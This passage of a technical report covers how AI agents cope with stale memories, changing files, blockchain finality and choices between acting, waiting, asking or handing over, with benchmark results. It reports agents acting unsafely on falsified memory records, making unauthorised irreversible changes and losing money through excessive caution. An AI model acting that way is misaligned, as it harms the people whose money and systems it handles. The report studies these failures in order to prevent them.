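The alert worked mainly when it prompted the agent to reread the file. In GLM 5.2's runs, the agent was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread a file after an alert. Without a reread, it was right in 2 of 8 cases if the alert arrived during its work, and in 4 of 14 if the alert arrived just as it was about to answer. A harness that receives a change notice should therefore reread the file itself or require the agent to do so.

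Showing the old and new text came closer to Concord but used far more tokens. Agents had to call a tool to see the difference, and the harness rejected any answer until they did. GLM 5.2 called this tool at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks.

Concord's perfect score comes from a small test that suits it. A result of 40 out of 40 is compatible with a failure rate of about 7 percent on similar tasks, at 95 percent confidence. The agents could only search, read and answer, and every change passed through the one editing tool that Concord monitored. This version will not detect edits that a person makes to a file in another program. For databases and web services, an adapter would have to rely on notices or regular checks, and regular checks can miss a change that is quickly followed by another.

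Repairing a tool result also does not change conclusions the agent has already drawn from it. If the agent in the shop example had already written in its plan that shipping is charged on an order of 60, Concord would correct the threshold but leave that sentence in place. With a harness such as Codex, a correction near the beginning of the context may also add computation, because the provider cannot reuse its earlier computations for everything after the correction. Token counts do not include this extra work.

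### Memory kept between sessions

Many agents save facts for later sessions, and these can be months old when the agent uses them. Often the agent gets no later message telling it that a fact is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The assistant should infer that the user can't cycle for now.

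Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios with three questions each. For the cyclist, one question asks whether the user still commutes by bicycle. Another assumes this and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third asks for a commuting plan for the week. The best of the tested models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 percent of all questions correctly. The difficulty was often in using the new information rather than finding it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one memory system in this benchmark failed to adapt its advice in 78.6 percent of the cases in which it had already retrieved the new evidence.

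Memory systems commonly search for entries whose wording resembles the question, which can return an outdated fact even when a newer entry directly replaces it. For example, "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" resembles a question about the cyclist's team as closely as the later entry that names TotalEnergies. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) collected 892 real facts that changed over time and reported results on 468 of them. This kind of search ranked an outdated version first for 53 percent of questions.

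Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 93 percent of questions, but the old version nearly always remained among the top five results, which the model reads together. Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the results after it. When the entries showed no dates, answer accuracy differed between the two systems by 30 points for one model and 66 for another. Overwriting the old entry avoids the problem, provided the software detects that both entries describe the same fact. One method put the current version first for 97 percent of questions, but for only 17 percent when later entries used short forms of names.

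Deleting old entries would also destroy useful history, such as where a customer lived when an earlier order shipped. *PACMI* (2026) therefore proposes that agents keep outdated memories as historical records, not use them in current decisions, and recheck everything derived from them. After a change of address, for example, an agent should review its saved restaurant suggestions.

Checks of this kind use more tokens as the changes become less explicit. Xiong and colleagues studied agents that rejoin a team after others have changed the shared plans. Their software selects which old memories the agent may still act on. It did not consistently help when updates explicitly replaced old facts. On a sample of the harder *STALE* scenarios, where a change in one fact undermines another, it raised accuracy from 33 to 59 percent but used about 2.3 times as many tokens as simpler methods. A system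 that revises memories as new information arrives reached 81 percent, but used four times as many tokens as their software.

An agent can reduce this work by checking only the records in its memory that affect its next action. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. Suppose a saved record lists a repository branch as unprotected, and the agent plans to overwrite the branch's history. StateWise removes or alters one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, StateWise verifies the record with a read-only query or, if the record concerns a preference, by asking the developer. It saves any correction for later tasks, has the agent plan once more, and checks the new action before allowing it.

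In 150 test cases, falsifying a single record reduced the share of correct and safe outcomes from 80.7 to 38.7 percent, and the agent took unsafe actions in 42.7 percent of cases. With StateWise, the share rose to 93.3 percent and the agent took no unsafe actions. That is higher than the 80.7 percent it achieved with correct records, so the extra planning and the final check probably account for some of the gain.

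Peng and colleagues also examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 possible cases in which an agent's continued use of outdated information was followed by a failure, a user's correction or an unsafe change. A model selected the candidates before the researchers checked the order of events, so the figure roughly indicates how often this happens in practice.

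## Waiting for a blockchain transaction to become final

A payment can disappear from a blockchain half an hour after an agent sees it, even if the agent read the latest data. The agent therefore has to decide how long to wait before it ships goods, pays out money or reports that a transfer succeeded. On some blockchains it can calculate the risk that a transaction will still be reversed after a given wait, and on others it can check whether the transaction is final.

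### Competing branches

A blockchain collects transactions in blocks. Each block includes a hash of the block before it, so nobody can alter an old transaction without changing every later block. The computers that keep copies of the chain, called nodes, must agree on the next block without a central operator.

Bitcoin does this through proof of work. Participants called miners race to find a number that gives their block's hash a required pattern. Finding one takes a huge number of attempts, but any node can check the result immediately. The network adjusts the difficulty so that a miner succeeds about every ten minutes.

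Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same time. Both blocks are valid and follow the same predecessor, but they may contain different transactions. *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto's 2008 paper introducing the currency, gives the rule for choosing between them. Each node builds on the block it received first and saves the other. When one branch becomes longer, meaning it contains more work, the nodes on the shorter branch switch to it.

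This switch is called a reorganisation. The node removes the losing branch's blocks and their transactions from the ledger. Most of these transactions return to the queue and soon enter another block. A transaction disappears for good if the winning branch contains one that conflicts with it, for example because the payer sent the same coins to somebody else (a double spend).

*Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) reconstructs a two-block reorganisation of Bitcoin on 23 March 2026 from the logs of 15 monitoring nodes. At 15:49 UTC the mining company AntPool announced a block, and two minutes later ViaBTC added another on top of it. A third company, Foundry, had its own blocks at the same two heights, but few nodes had received them. At 15:55 Foundry announced a third block, which made its branch the longest.

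Ten of the 15 nodes had all of Foundry's blocks within about 35 seconds. The other five did not have them until some time between 16:01 and 16:05. If an agent had queried one of these five at 16:00 about a payment in AntPool's block, the node would have reported two confirmations (the block with the payment and one after it), even though the other ten nodes had already received the branch that replaced both blocks. Some participants in the discussion suspected that Foundry had held its blocks back on purpose, which miners can do to waste their rivals' work. Another estimated that Bitcoin has a two-block reorganisation about once every three years.

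### The chance of a successful double spend

Under proof of work, a transaction never becomes final, but the chance of a reversal shrinks with each new block. Nakamoto calculated how fast it shrinks. Suppose a buyer pays a merchant and immediately starts mining a secret branch that sends the same coins back to the buyer. The merchant waits until *z* more blocks have followed the one with the payment, then ships the goods. If the secret branch ever catches up, the buyer can publish it and take the money back.

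Let *q* be the attacker's share of all mining power and *p* = 1 − *q* the share of the honest miners. Each new block belongs to the attacker with probability *q*. Let *r* be the probability that the attacker ever makes up a deficit of one block. With probability *q*, the attacker finds the next block and has made it up. With probability *p*, the honest miners find it and the deficit grows to two blocks, which the attacker makes up with probability *r*². Therefore:

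*r* = *q* + *pr*²

This equation has the solutions *r* = 1 and *r* = *q*/*p*. If *q* is below one half, *r* = *q*/*p*, and the attacker makes up a deficit of *z* blocks with probability (*q*/*p*)^*z*. If *q* is one half or more, *r* = 1, so the attacker eventually catches up however long the merchant waits.

With a 10 percent share, the chance of making up six blocks is (1/9)^6, or about 1 in 531,000. The real risk is higher because the attacker was already mining while the merchant waited. If the honest blocks take the average time, the attacker finds λ = *zq*/*p* blocks on average during the wait. The chance of finding exactly *k* is then λ^*k* e^(−λ)/*k*!, which is the Poisson distribution, and the attacker still has to make up *z* − *k* blocks. Adding up all the cases gives the chance of success:

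P = 1 − Σ (from *k* = 0 to *z*) [λ^*k* e^(−λ)/*k*!] × [1 − (*q*/*p*)^(*z*−*k*)]

For *q* = 0.1, the chance is 20 percent after one further block, 5 percent after two and 0.024 percent after six, or about an hour. An attacker with 30 percent of the mining power still has an 18 percent chance after five blocks, and the chance falls below 0.1 percent only after 24 blocks, or about four hours. Nakamoto counts only the blocks after the one that holds the payment, but most wallets also count that block.

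The formula slightly understates the attacker's chance of success because it assumes that honest blocks take the average time. When they take longer, the attacker has more time to find blocks. The exact chance that the attacker finds *k* blocks before the honest miners find *z* is C(*z* + *k* − 1, *k*) *p*^*z* *q*^*k*. Using this in place of the Poisson term raises the calculated risk for *q* = 0.1 and *z* = 6 from 0.024 to 0.059 percent. Ozisik and Levine (2017) checked Nakamoto's model with a simulation and also found one of its components to be imperfect. The table shows how many further blocks a merchant needs to keep the attacker's chance below 0.1 percent.

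| Attacker's share of mining power | Nakamoto's formula | Exact block times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | 11 | 13 |
| 30% | 24 | 32 |
| 40% | 89 | 133 |

### When counting confirmations fails

The result depends heavily on *q*, which the merchant can only guess. Miners' shares on an ordinary day are a poor guide, because an attacker can rent mining machines for a few hours. Small currencies are the most exposed, because it may cost little to rent more power than all their regular miners have. Attackers did this to Ethereum Classic in 2020.

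The formula also assumes that all honest miners work on one branch. If a network fault separates them, each side builds its own branch, and the network discards one side's blocks when the connection returns. Even ordinary delays briefly divide the work, as they may have done in March 2026. The formula further assumes that the attacker has no head start, so Nakamoto has the merchant create a new receiving address shortly before the payment. This keeps the buyer from mining a secret branch in advance until it happens to be ahead.

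Finally, every node must apply the same rules about which blocks are valid. A software fault or a dispute about the rules can make some nodes accept a block that others reject. *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* (Faridi, 2026) describes a planned revival of a minority branch of Bitcoin that follows BIP-110, a proposal to limit the non-financial data in transactions. A payment can have any number of confirmations on one branch and not exist on the other. The branches also lack replay protection, so someone can copy a signed payment from one branch and make it take effect on the other too.

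### Finality by vote

Ethereum, the largest blockchain for programs that handle money, reaches finality by voting. Its voters, called validators, each lock up a deposit called a stake. One validator may propose a block in each 12-second slot, and 32 slots form an epoch of 6.4 minutes. In each epoch, every validator votes on a checkpoint, which is normally the first block of the epoch. A checkpoint is justified once validators with two-thirds of the total stake have voted for it. It normally becomes final when validators justify the next checkpoint too.

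Two conflicting checkpoints could become final only if each received votes from two-thirds of the stake. The two groups of voters would then overlap by at least one-third of the stake, and the validators in both groups would have signed contradictory votes, so the protocol could destroy their deposits. A slow network can postpone finality, but the Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* page notes that the guarantee against conflicting final checkpoints holds however long messages take.

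According to the Foundation, finality takes between 13 and 19 minutes. The time depends on a block's position in its epoch. A block at the end of an epoch waits for about two more epochs of voting, or 12.8 minutes, and a block at the start waits for about three, or 19.2 minutes. The average is about 16 minutes. *Ethereum’s Four-Minute Finality Plan Could Cut Settlement Costs* (Jones, 2026) reports a proposal to cut the wait to four minutes by separating the votes that choose the next block from the votes that make blocks final.

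When validators lose contact with each other, a blockchain must either halt or let branches grow that it may later discard, which is the tradeoff that the CAP theorem describes. Ethereum keeps adding blocks but stops finalizing them if it can't collect votes from two-thirds of the stake. Finalization stopped twice in May 2023, the second time for more than an hour.

### Latest, safe and finalized

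A program can ask an Ethereum node for the *latest*, *safe* or *finalized* block. The latest block is usually only seconds old, and another branch may still replace it. ethPandaOps, a team of Ethereum engineers, counted 1,900 blocks discarded this way in 131 days, or more than 14 a day (*Fast Confirmation Rule on Mainnet*, 2026). The median discarded block had votes from only 0.4 percent of the validators assigned to its slot.

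On many nodes, *safe* means the last justified checkpoint, roughly one epoch behind the newest block. This is changing with the Fast Confirmation Rule, under which a node checks how many validators voted for each block and can confirm it after about 13 seconds. The rule assumes that messages between honest validators arrive in less than eight seconds and that at least 75 percent of the stake is honest.

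Engineers at ethPandaOps used recorded votes to estimate how the rule would have worked during those 131 days. They treated a block as confirmed if at least 95 percent of the validators assigned to its slot voted for it. The vote reached this level in 96.9 percent of slots, while the highest share for any of the 1,900 discarded blocks was 47.8 percent. The engineers did not run the full rule or test it against a deliberate attack.

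Faltin (2026), in *Ethereum's safe block tag and Fast Confirmation Rule*, warns operators that the change can take effect without a new command. If an agent's tool already waits for *safe* before it credits a deposit, an update to somebody else's node could cut that wait from minutes to 13 seconds and weaken the guarantee, with no change to the tool's own code. Different versions of the software may also return different results. *FCR Implementation Divergence* (ethPandaOps, 2026) compared two early implementations and found that they disagreed on 1.2 percent of slots.

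A node gives no error when fast confirmation stops working. It keeps returning the last block it confirmed or falls back to the finalized one, and both are valid responses. The agent's software has to compare the block's timestamp with the current time to detect the failure.

### Rollups

Many transactions now take place on rollups, which are chains that process transactions cheaply and record the data on a parent chain, often Ethereum. On the rollup Arbitrum, a server called the sequencer puts transactions in order and announces the result in less than a second. It then groups the transactions into batches, which the rollup posts to Ethereum.

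Arbitrum nodes offer the same three levels, but Arbitrum's *Finality and chain reorganizations* guide defines them by what has happened to the batch.

| Level | What has happened | What can still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| *latest* | The sequencer has ordered and run the transaction | The sequencer may break its promise, or Ethereum may reorganise |
| *safe* | The batch is in a block that Ethereum nodes report as *safe* | A deep reorganisation of Ethereum |
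| *finalized* | The batch is in a finalized Ethereum block | Only the reversal of a finalized Ethereum block |

A transaction on Arbitrum takes longer to become final than one on Ethereum because the rollup has to post the batch first. A chain built on top of another rollup has to wait for that rollup as well. Some chains advertise finality within seconds because a committee signs a statement that the data is available. Arbitrum explains that this signature lets the chain post less data but does not make the transaction final.

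Waiting for 12 further blocks, a habit from older blockchains, gives almost no protection on a rollup that produces a block every 250 milliseconds, because 12 blocks take only three seconds. Ethereum needs 13 minutes to finalize a block, and the rollup produces more than 3,000 blocks in that time. An agent should request the *finalized* level instead of counting blocks. Before it relies on this level on an unfamiliar chain, its developers should check what the chain's nodes return, because some parent chains return their newest block for all three levels, which makes *finalized* the same as *latest*.

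### A successful write that is not final

An agent may mistake a tool's report of success for finality. Chainlink, a company that connects blockchains with outside data, offers a service for running programs that read from and write to many chains. When a program writes to a chain, the service can return the status SUCCESS. According to Chainlink's *Finality and Confidence Levels* documentation, this status means that a block includes the transaction, but a reorganisation could still remove it.

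If that happens, the service submits the transaction again, with a higher fee if necessary. The new version may have a different hash, the identifier used to look up a transaction, and the service doesn't notify the program of the change. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, saves the hash and looks it up an hour later. It finds nothing, although the supplier has been paid in a transaction with a different hash. If the agent concludes that the payment failed and pays again, the supplier receives the money twice.

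Chainlink advises developers of critical applications to read the state of the chain again after a chosen number of confirmations. An agent should look for the effect of the payment, such as an entry in the supplier's account with the right invoice number, because that stays the same even if the hash changes. It also has to specify which block to read, because the service defaults to the latest one, and a check there could confirm a payment that still isn't final. On most supported chains, the program can request the finalized block by name. For Polygon, the service treats a block as final once it is 500 blocks deep.

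Web payments by agents have a similar weakness. The web server needs an answer within moments, when the blockchain may still reverse the payment (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026, *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*).

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

The deepest reorganisation in Monero's history shows what can happen when *q* approaches or passes one half. FXStreet's *Monero suffers deepest-ever blockchain reorganization, invalidating 118 transactions* (2025) reports that Qubic, another blockchain project, had acquired more than half of Monero's mining power in August 2025. On 14 September, Qubic published a longer branch that replaced 18 blocks, covering 36 minutes, and invalidated 118 confirmed transactions. Monero's software normally lets people spend money they receive after ten blocks. A merchant who shipped goods on that basis could have lost both the goods and the payment.

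A software fault caused a 13-block reorganisation of Litecoin on 25 April 2026. Nodes with outdated software accepted an invalid transaction in Litecoin's privacy layer, and an attack exploiting the same fault disrupted major mining pools, according to a project statement quoted by ForkLog. Attackers moved the invalid coins to exchanges that swap one currency for another. The competing branches existed for more than three hours, according to The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history*, and some of these exchanges reported losses. ThreatCluster's *Litecoin Faces Major Exploit* puts the exposure of one service, NEAR Intents, at about $600,000, though its actual loss may be lower.

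The swap services were vulnerable because they paid out on a different blockchain, where the payouts remained after Litecoin removed the deposits. Nakamoto's formula could not have given them a safe number of blocks to wait for, since nodes with up-to-date software would have rejected the invalid branch at any length. Litecoin normally adds a block every two and a half minutes, so 13 blocks in three hours was far too few. An agent that monitored the rate of new blocks could have noticed this and paused.

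On 30 August 2026, an attacker exploited Tectonic, a financial service on Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com. The chain's validators then discarded 11,000 blocks to recover the money. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) reports that this erased nearly two hours of transactions. The rollback helped the victims, but a merchant who had shipped goods for an unrelated payment during those two hours could have lost that payment. Waiting for the chain's usual confirmation doesn't protect against validators deciding to suspend the usual rules, so an agent that deals with a small chain should limit how much it has at stake at any time.

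Software that acts automatically can lose money when even a single block is reorganised. On 31 October 2026, THORChain, a network that swaps currencies between blockchains, recorded a deposit of 10 ether, and a one-block reorganisation then removed the deposit from Ethereum. The requested swap failed because the price had moved out of range, so THORChain sent a refund for money it had never received. It also refunded a genuine deposit from the same wallet, and its vault ended up 10 ether short.

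The shortfall triggered an automatic safety mechanism that paused Ethereum processing and stopped new swaps on most connected networks. Four days later, 10 of 13 networks were working normally, according to 品傳媒's *THORChain修復區塊重組漏洞 恢復多數跨鏈交換、RUNE單日漲15%* (2026). There is no evidence that anyone caused the error on purpose, but THORChain warned that an attacker could exploit it. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and accepts each number only once. After a deposit disappears, its sender can reuse its number for a different transaction, which permanently prevents the deposit from returning.

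THORChain had already prepared for reorganisations on chains like Bitcoin. In *Potential insolvency issues arising from losses due to chain reorgs*, the security firm Zellic describes how the software checks a replacement block for transactions it has already reported. If one is missing, the software reports the missing transaction and reverses the related entries in THORChain's records. But correcting the records does not bring back money that has left the vault. Zellic notes that the people who supply the vaults' funds share such losses, and that the losses could leave the vaults unable to cover what they owe.

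### Waiting in practice

An agent's developers should set how final a transaction must be for each type of action, based on what the agent could not undo. Arbitrum recommends *finalized* for crediting deposits, releasing funds and anything else that is irreversible. For small amounts or a pending balance, *safe* is enough, and so is *latest* if the software can handle a reorganisation. For a live display, *latest* is fine as long as users can see that the figure is unconfirmed.

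On a proof-of-work chain, the developers instead choose how many blocks to wait for. Suppose an agent sells an item for $10,000 and waits for six further blocks. If the buyer attempts a double spend, the expected loss is about $6 when the buyer has 10 percent of the mining power and about $1,560 when the buyer has 30 percent. Estimating the attacker's share of mining power cautiously is therefore more important than making the rest of the calculation precise. The price of one item can also understate the risk, because an attacker can reverse several payments with the same secret branch. THORChain therefore sets the number of confirmations by the total value of the transactions in a block, so that an attack should cost more than it gains.

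Waiting for confirmations is sometimes worthwhile even when no money is at risk. Todd, who develops software that uses Bitcoin to timestamp documents, has his server wait for five confirmations by default. The server only makes payments to itself, but he would have to repair its database by hand after a double spend. An agent that records a payment in several other systems may have to make similar repairs if the payment is reversed.

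If the agent uses information that is not yet final, its software should expect some of it to disappear. Arbitrum describes a method that works for any chain:

1. Save the hash of each block along with its height, which is its position in the chain.
2. When a new block arrives, check that the previous hash it contains matches the saved one.
3. If it does not, go back to the most recent block that still matches the chain.
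4. Discard everything recorded after that block and read the chain again from there.

The harness should check the transactions already on record and any others that the new branch may contain. It should also keep provisional deposits separate from final ones and allow payouts only from final deposits. This rule has to cover refunds, which are easy to overlook because they seem to return money that the agent already has. The rule would have delayed THORChain's refund until the software detected that the deposit was gone.

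The harness also has to check whether finality is still advancing. On Ethereum, the newest finalized block is normally between 13 and 19 minutes old. If it is more than 20 minutes old, the chain has probably missed a round of finality, and after about 26 minutes it has missed two. The cause may be the chain or the agent's node, so the harness should compare the block's hash and age with those from a node that another company runs. If both nodes show the same delay, the agent should hold all irreversible actions until finality resumes. It can still read data and prepare payments in the meantime.

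An agent facing a deadline may try to switch to *safe* or *latest* during such a delay. This would remove the protection just when a reversal is most likely, so the harness should not let the model switch on its own. The danger is easy to miss on a rollup, because the sequencer keeps confirming new transactions in less than a second even when it cannot post them to Ethereum.

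## Deciding whether to act, wait, ask or hand over

Sometimes an agent cannot wait for information to become final, because the chance to act will be gone by then. For example, a shop may have to ship an order before the customer's payment settles, or lose the sale. The agent then has to weigh the risk of acting if the outcome is bad against what it would lose by waiting if the outcome is good.

### When acting now is better

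Let *p* be the chance that the outcome turns out badly, and *L* the loss in that case if the agent has already acted. Let *d* be the cost of having waited if the outcome turns out well. Acting now costs *pL* on average. Waiting for the outcome costs (1 − *p*)*d*, because an agent that waits loses nothing when the outcome is bad. Acting now is therefore better only if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*d*

or, solved for *p*, only if *p* < *d*/(*L* + *d*).

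Suppose an agent is about to buy a $400 non-refundable flight for an employee whose manager has not yet approved the trip. The fare will rise by $60 before the manager replies. Buying now is better only if the chance of refusal is below 60/460, or 13 percent. If the manager refuses one trip in five, buying now wastes $80 on average and waiting adds $48, so the agent should wait.

A rough estimate of *p* is often enough, because a wrong choice near the threshold costs little. If the true chance of refusal is 15 percent, buying now costs $60 on average and waiting costs $51, a difference of only $9. The rule compares average costs, which is reasonable for many small decisions but not for a single loss that could ruin the business, so an agent also needs a fixed limit on *L*.

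### The value of keeping an option open

In an early economic study of irreversible decisions, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. A landowner who preserves a forest can still turn it into farmland later, but cannot restore it after clearing it. An owner who expects to learn more about the forest's value should therefore demand a higher return before clearing it.

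The same reasoning applies to a shop with a $100 order, goods that cost $60, and a 30 percent chance that the payment fails. Shipping now earns 0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $60 = $10 on average, while never shipping earns nothing. If the shop can wait and ship only if the payment settles, it earns 0.7 × $40 = $28 on average.

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) divides the value of waiting into two parts. The simple option value, $10 here, is what the shop gains from being able to ship later even if it learns nothing in the meantime. The quasi-option value, the other $18, is what learning adds. Acting now is better only if it earns more than the two together.

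If waiting reveals nothing, the quasi-option value is zero. Shipping later then earns the same $10 as shipping now, so any cost of delay makes shipping now better. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved.

A query is useful only if its answer could change what the agent does. If the agent knows that a payment is still open, a finality check cannot change its decision, because the check returns "unknown" both for payments that will later settle and for those that will fail. An agent that does not know whether the payment has an outcome yet should check once.

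Acting immediately is sometimes more cautious than waiting. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) analyses pollution that may permanently damage a lake. A city that treats its sewage can stop if treatment proves unnecessary, but it cannot bring back a dead lake. Likewise, an agent that finds a company's access key on a public website should disable the key immediately, because the company can issue a new one within the hour but cannot take back data that somebody has copied.

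Often some options expire before others. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a business with two suppliers. The cheaper one stops taking orders before an updated demand forecast arrives, while the more expensive one accepts orders afterwards. If the updated forecast is worth at least as much as the delay costs, the business should decide only on the cheaper supplier's order now and leave the other for later. When late orders carried a surcharge above about 0.54 per unit, ordering early from the expensive supplier became the best choice in some situations.

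### A shop with a ten-minute deadline

FinalityBench, which Sharma published in September 2026, tests these decisions on simulated orders, each with one pending card charge. A hidden log records what actually happens to the charge and sends messages to four business systems: the payment processor's records, the accounting ledger, the order system and the bank feed. Messages can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all, so the systems may show conflicting information for minutes.

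The agent never sees the log, but its finality check reads from it directly. Reading one of the four systems takes one simulated second and a finality check takes five. The agent can make 40 calls in total. One of the tasks is the order described earlier, whose settlement message never reaches the processor's records. Its full timeline, with what each source reveals, is as follows:

| Time | What happens | What the agent can find out |
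|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | The merchant submits the charge | The agent is not yet involved |
| 2:00 | The agent takes over | The processor's record reads "submitted", the order system reads "placed", and the ledger shows only that the merchant submitted a charge. The finality check returns "unknown" |
| 5:00 | The charge settles, but the messages to the processor's records and the order system are lost | The finality check returns "settled" |
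| 6:00 | The bank publishes its next batch of payments | The bank feed shows the money |
| 10:00 | The customer cancels if the goods have not shipped | The agent can no longer ship |

An agent that waits until 5:00 and checks again can ship with almost five minutes to spare. Checking continuously from 2:00 would use up all 40 calls by 5:20. That is enough here, but the agent would miss a charge that settled at 7:00. If it pauses for 20 seconds between checks, the calls last until the deadline.

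Sharma wrote nine policies as fixed programs without a language model and ran each five times on 321 tasks. The loss is the difference between the merchant's final position under a policy and its final position under a reference policy that has advance information about when and how the charge will resolve. The table shows four of the policies.

| Policy | Exactly right | Mean loss | Irreversible action before the outcome existed |
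|---|---|---|---|
| Ships as soon as the ledger shows a submitted charge | 65.7% | $163.61 | 66.0% of tasks |
| Alternates between reading and deciding | 54.0% | $128.19 | None |
| Does the same, but looks again before any irreversible action | 53.5% | $129.61 | None |
| Takes irreversible action only after the finality check returns an outcome | 85.4% | $31.37 | None |

Looking again did not help because it meant rereading the same lagging record. The last policy, which Sharma calls the finality gate, avoids this problem by not relying on that record. It had a lower mean loss than every policy without a gate in all 45 combinations of costs that Sharma tried.

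### Outcomes that come too late

The finality gate loses money mainly when the charge settles or fails after the ten-minute deadline. It was never exactly right on these tasks and lost an average of $245.16 per task.

Goods in FinalityBench cost the merchant 60 percent of the price. If the merchant ships and the charge fails, the loss *L* is 60 percent of the price. If the merchant waits past the deadline and the charge then settles, the lost profit *d* is 40 percent. Shipping is better if *p*, the probability that the charge fails, is below 0.4/(0.6 + 0.4), or 0.4. The finality gate's largest loss, $1,442.60, consists of $1,399.60 in lost profit on the most expensive order, an $18 fee for handing the case to an analyst and a $25 dispute fee.

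The fees matter more for small orders. If missing the deadline always adds the $18 fee, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 18/*V*, where *V* is the price in dollars. For the cheapest order, at $24.99, the threshold is above 1, so the merchant should ship it even if the charge is certain to fail, because the goods cost less than the analyst's fee.

The policy that ships at the first sign of a charge was exactly right on half of the late cases, which suggests that about half of those charges settled. With *p* at 0.5, holding is the better choice because, before fees, shipping every late order would cost 30 percent of the price on average and holding every one would cost 20 percent. The finality gate's decisions were therefore usually sensible, and most of the $245 is the cost of not knowing the outcome in time. The same gate would be a bad policy for a merchant whose late charges fail only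 5 percent of the time, because holding would cost 38 percent of the price on average and shipping only 3 percent.

The agent should use the value of *p* at the deadline, which can be much higher than at the start. Suppose that out of 1,000 charges, 950 settle and 50 fail, and that 931 of the settlements and 25 of the failures are reported within eight minutes. That leaves 44 charges without a result, 25 of which will fail. If the agent still has no result after eight minutes, the chance of failure has risen from 5 to 57 percent, and the agent should not ship.

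An agent would therefore do better than the finality gate by waiting until shortly before the deadline, checking once more, and applying the threshold if there is still no outcome. Waiting does no extra harm when the goods only have to leave by a certain time. If every minute of delay does harm, the agent may have to decide sooner.

### Language models on the same orders

Sharma also ran three of Google's Gemini models on 86 episodes chosen to cover every type of task. Gemini 3.6 Flash and the finality gate were each exactly right in 93.0 percent of them, but the model's mean loss was $13.99, compared with $6.30 for the gate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right in 87.2 percent, with a mean loss of $13.82, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right in 64.0 percent, with a mean loss of $82.83.

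The models used the finality check in 99.6 percent of episodes. They took an irreversible action before the outcome existed in 0.4 percent, about one episode in the whole test. Their losses came more often from excessive caution than from acting too early. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost money on only two of the nine task types: charges that fail and need a new submission, and charges that resolve after the deadline.

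Both Gemini 3.6 Flash and the gate missed about six episodes, so one or two expensive orders could explain the difference in their losses. The test is also narrow, because it is the work of one author, all three models come from one company, and rate limits kept two open models from finishing. The prompt included the fact that a submitted charge has no outcome until the processor produces one, which an agent that assumes synchrony overlooks. It did not include a recommendation to wait or any mention of the finality check.

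The finality check in FinalityBench also always works. Sharma did not test a slow, limited or missing check, so the results show how useful an authoritative source is but not how well models weigh conflicting records without one.

### Holds, trials and partial actions

An agent can often take some steps now instead of committing fully or doing nothing. In the shop, it can have the goods packed and labelled at 2:00 and delay only the dispatch.

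A hold keeps an opportunity open for a fee, *h*, which is owed whatever happens. It is better than acting now if *h* is below *pL*, and better than waiting if *h* is below (1 − *p*)*d*. In the flight example, *pL* was $80 and (1 − *p*)*d* was $48, so if the airline will hold the fare for $15 until the manager replies, the agent should take the hold. A refundable ticket works the same way, with the extra fare as the fee. The agent has to record when the hold expires and cancel any reservation it no longer needs.

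A small trial helps if its result predicts the result of the full action. An agent can send $1 to a new supplier before it sends $5,000, or update one server before it updates a hundred. The $1 payment can reveal a mistyped account number, but only once that payment is final. A trial payment cannot show whether a particular customer's pending charge will settle.

Acting in part helps when a small part of the action brings most of the benefit. If a customer has ordered $500 of equipment and needs a $20 adapter today, the agent can ship the adapter now and hold the rest until the payment settles. Shipping half of an order halves the possible loss but usually also halves the benefit, so on average it is no better than the best choice for the whole order.

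Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared such moves in *Agents' Last Doubt*. They saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted type of action from each one: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task as usual. They scored each attempt on success, minus penalties for interactions and for unauthorised irreversible actions. They also trained a separate program, SURE-Act, to choose the type of action with the highest predicted score, and it improved the average results of all three Qwen3 models they tested.

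Asking a question did not make the rest of the task safe. Agents made an unauthorised irreversible change in 4.3 percent of runs that began with a question to the user, compared with 3.7 percent of runs that began with an irreversible change. The two groups are not fully comparable, since an irreversible change was possible at far fewer decision points. Even so, an agent can act too early after asking, so its software should decide again whether to act, wait, ask or hand over before every irreversible action.

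### Handing the decision to someone else

An agent can also pass a decision to a person or to a stronger model. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) weighs the expected cost of a mistake against the cost of handing over. If a mistake costs *W* and the person's time costs *F*, an agent that is right with probability *c* should hand over when (1 − *c*)*W* > *F*, or equivalently when *c* < 1 − *F*/*W*. With the $18 fee from FinalityBench, the agent should hand over if it is less than 70 percent sure when the possible loss is $60, and if it is less than 97 percent sure when the possible loss is $600.

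This formula assumes the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies agents that can pass a task to a stronger agent, replaces the 1 with the stronger agent's reliability. If the stronger agent is 95 percent reliable, the two thresholds fall to 65 and 92 percent. They rise again if the first agent still has many expensive steps left.

Neither formula includes the time it takes to get an answer. If the reply comes after the deadline, handing over costs the shop both the fee and the sale. A person also cannot know how a pending payment will turn out. But a person may be able to accept the risk on the shop's behalf, and the customer may agree to a later delivery, which lowers *d*. The agent should therefore ask early, state the deadline and the possible losses, and say what it will do if nobody replies.

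Models differ widely in when they hand over a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate a prediction would be in such cases. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. Neither size nor model family predicted this threshold.

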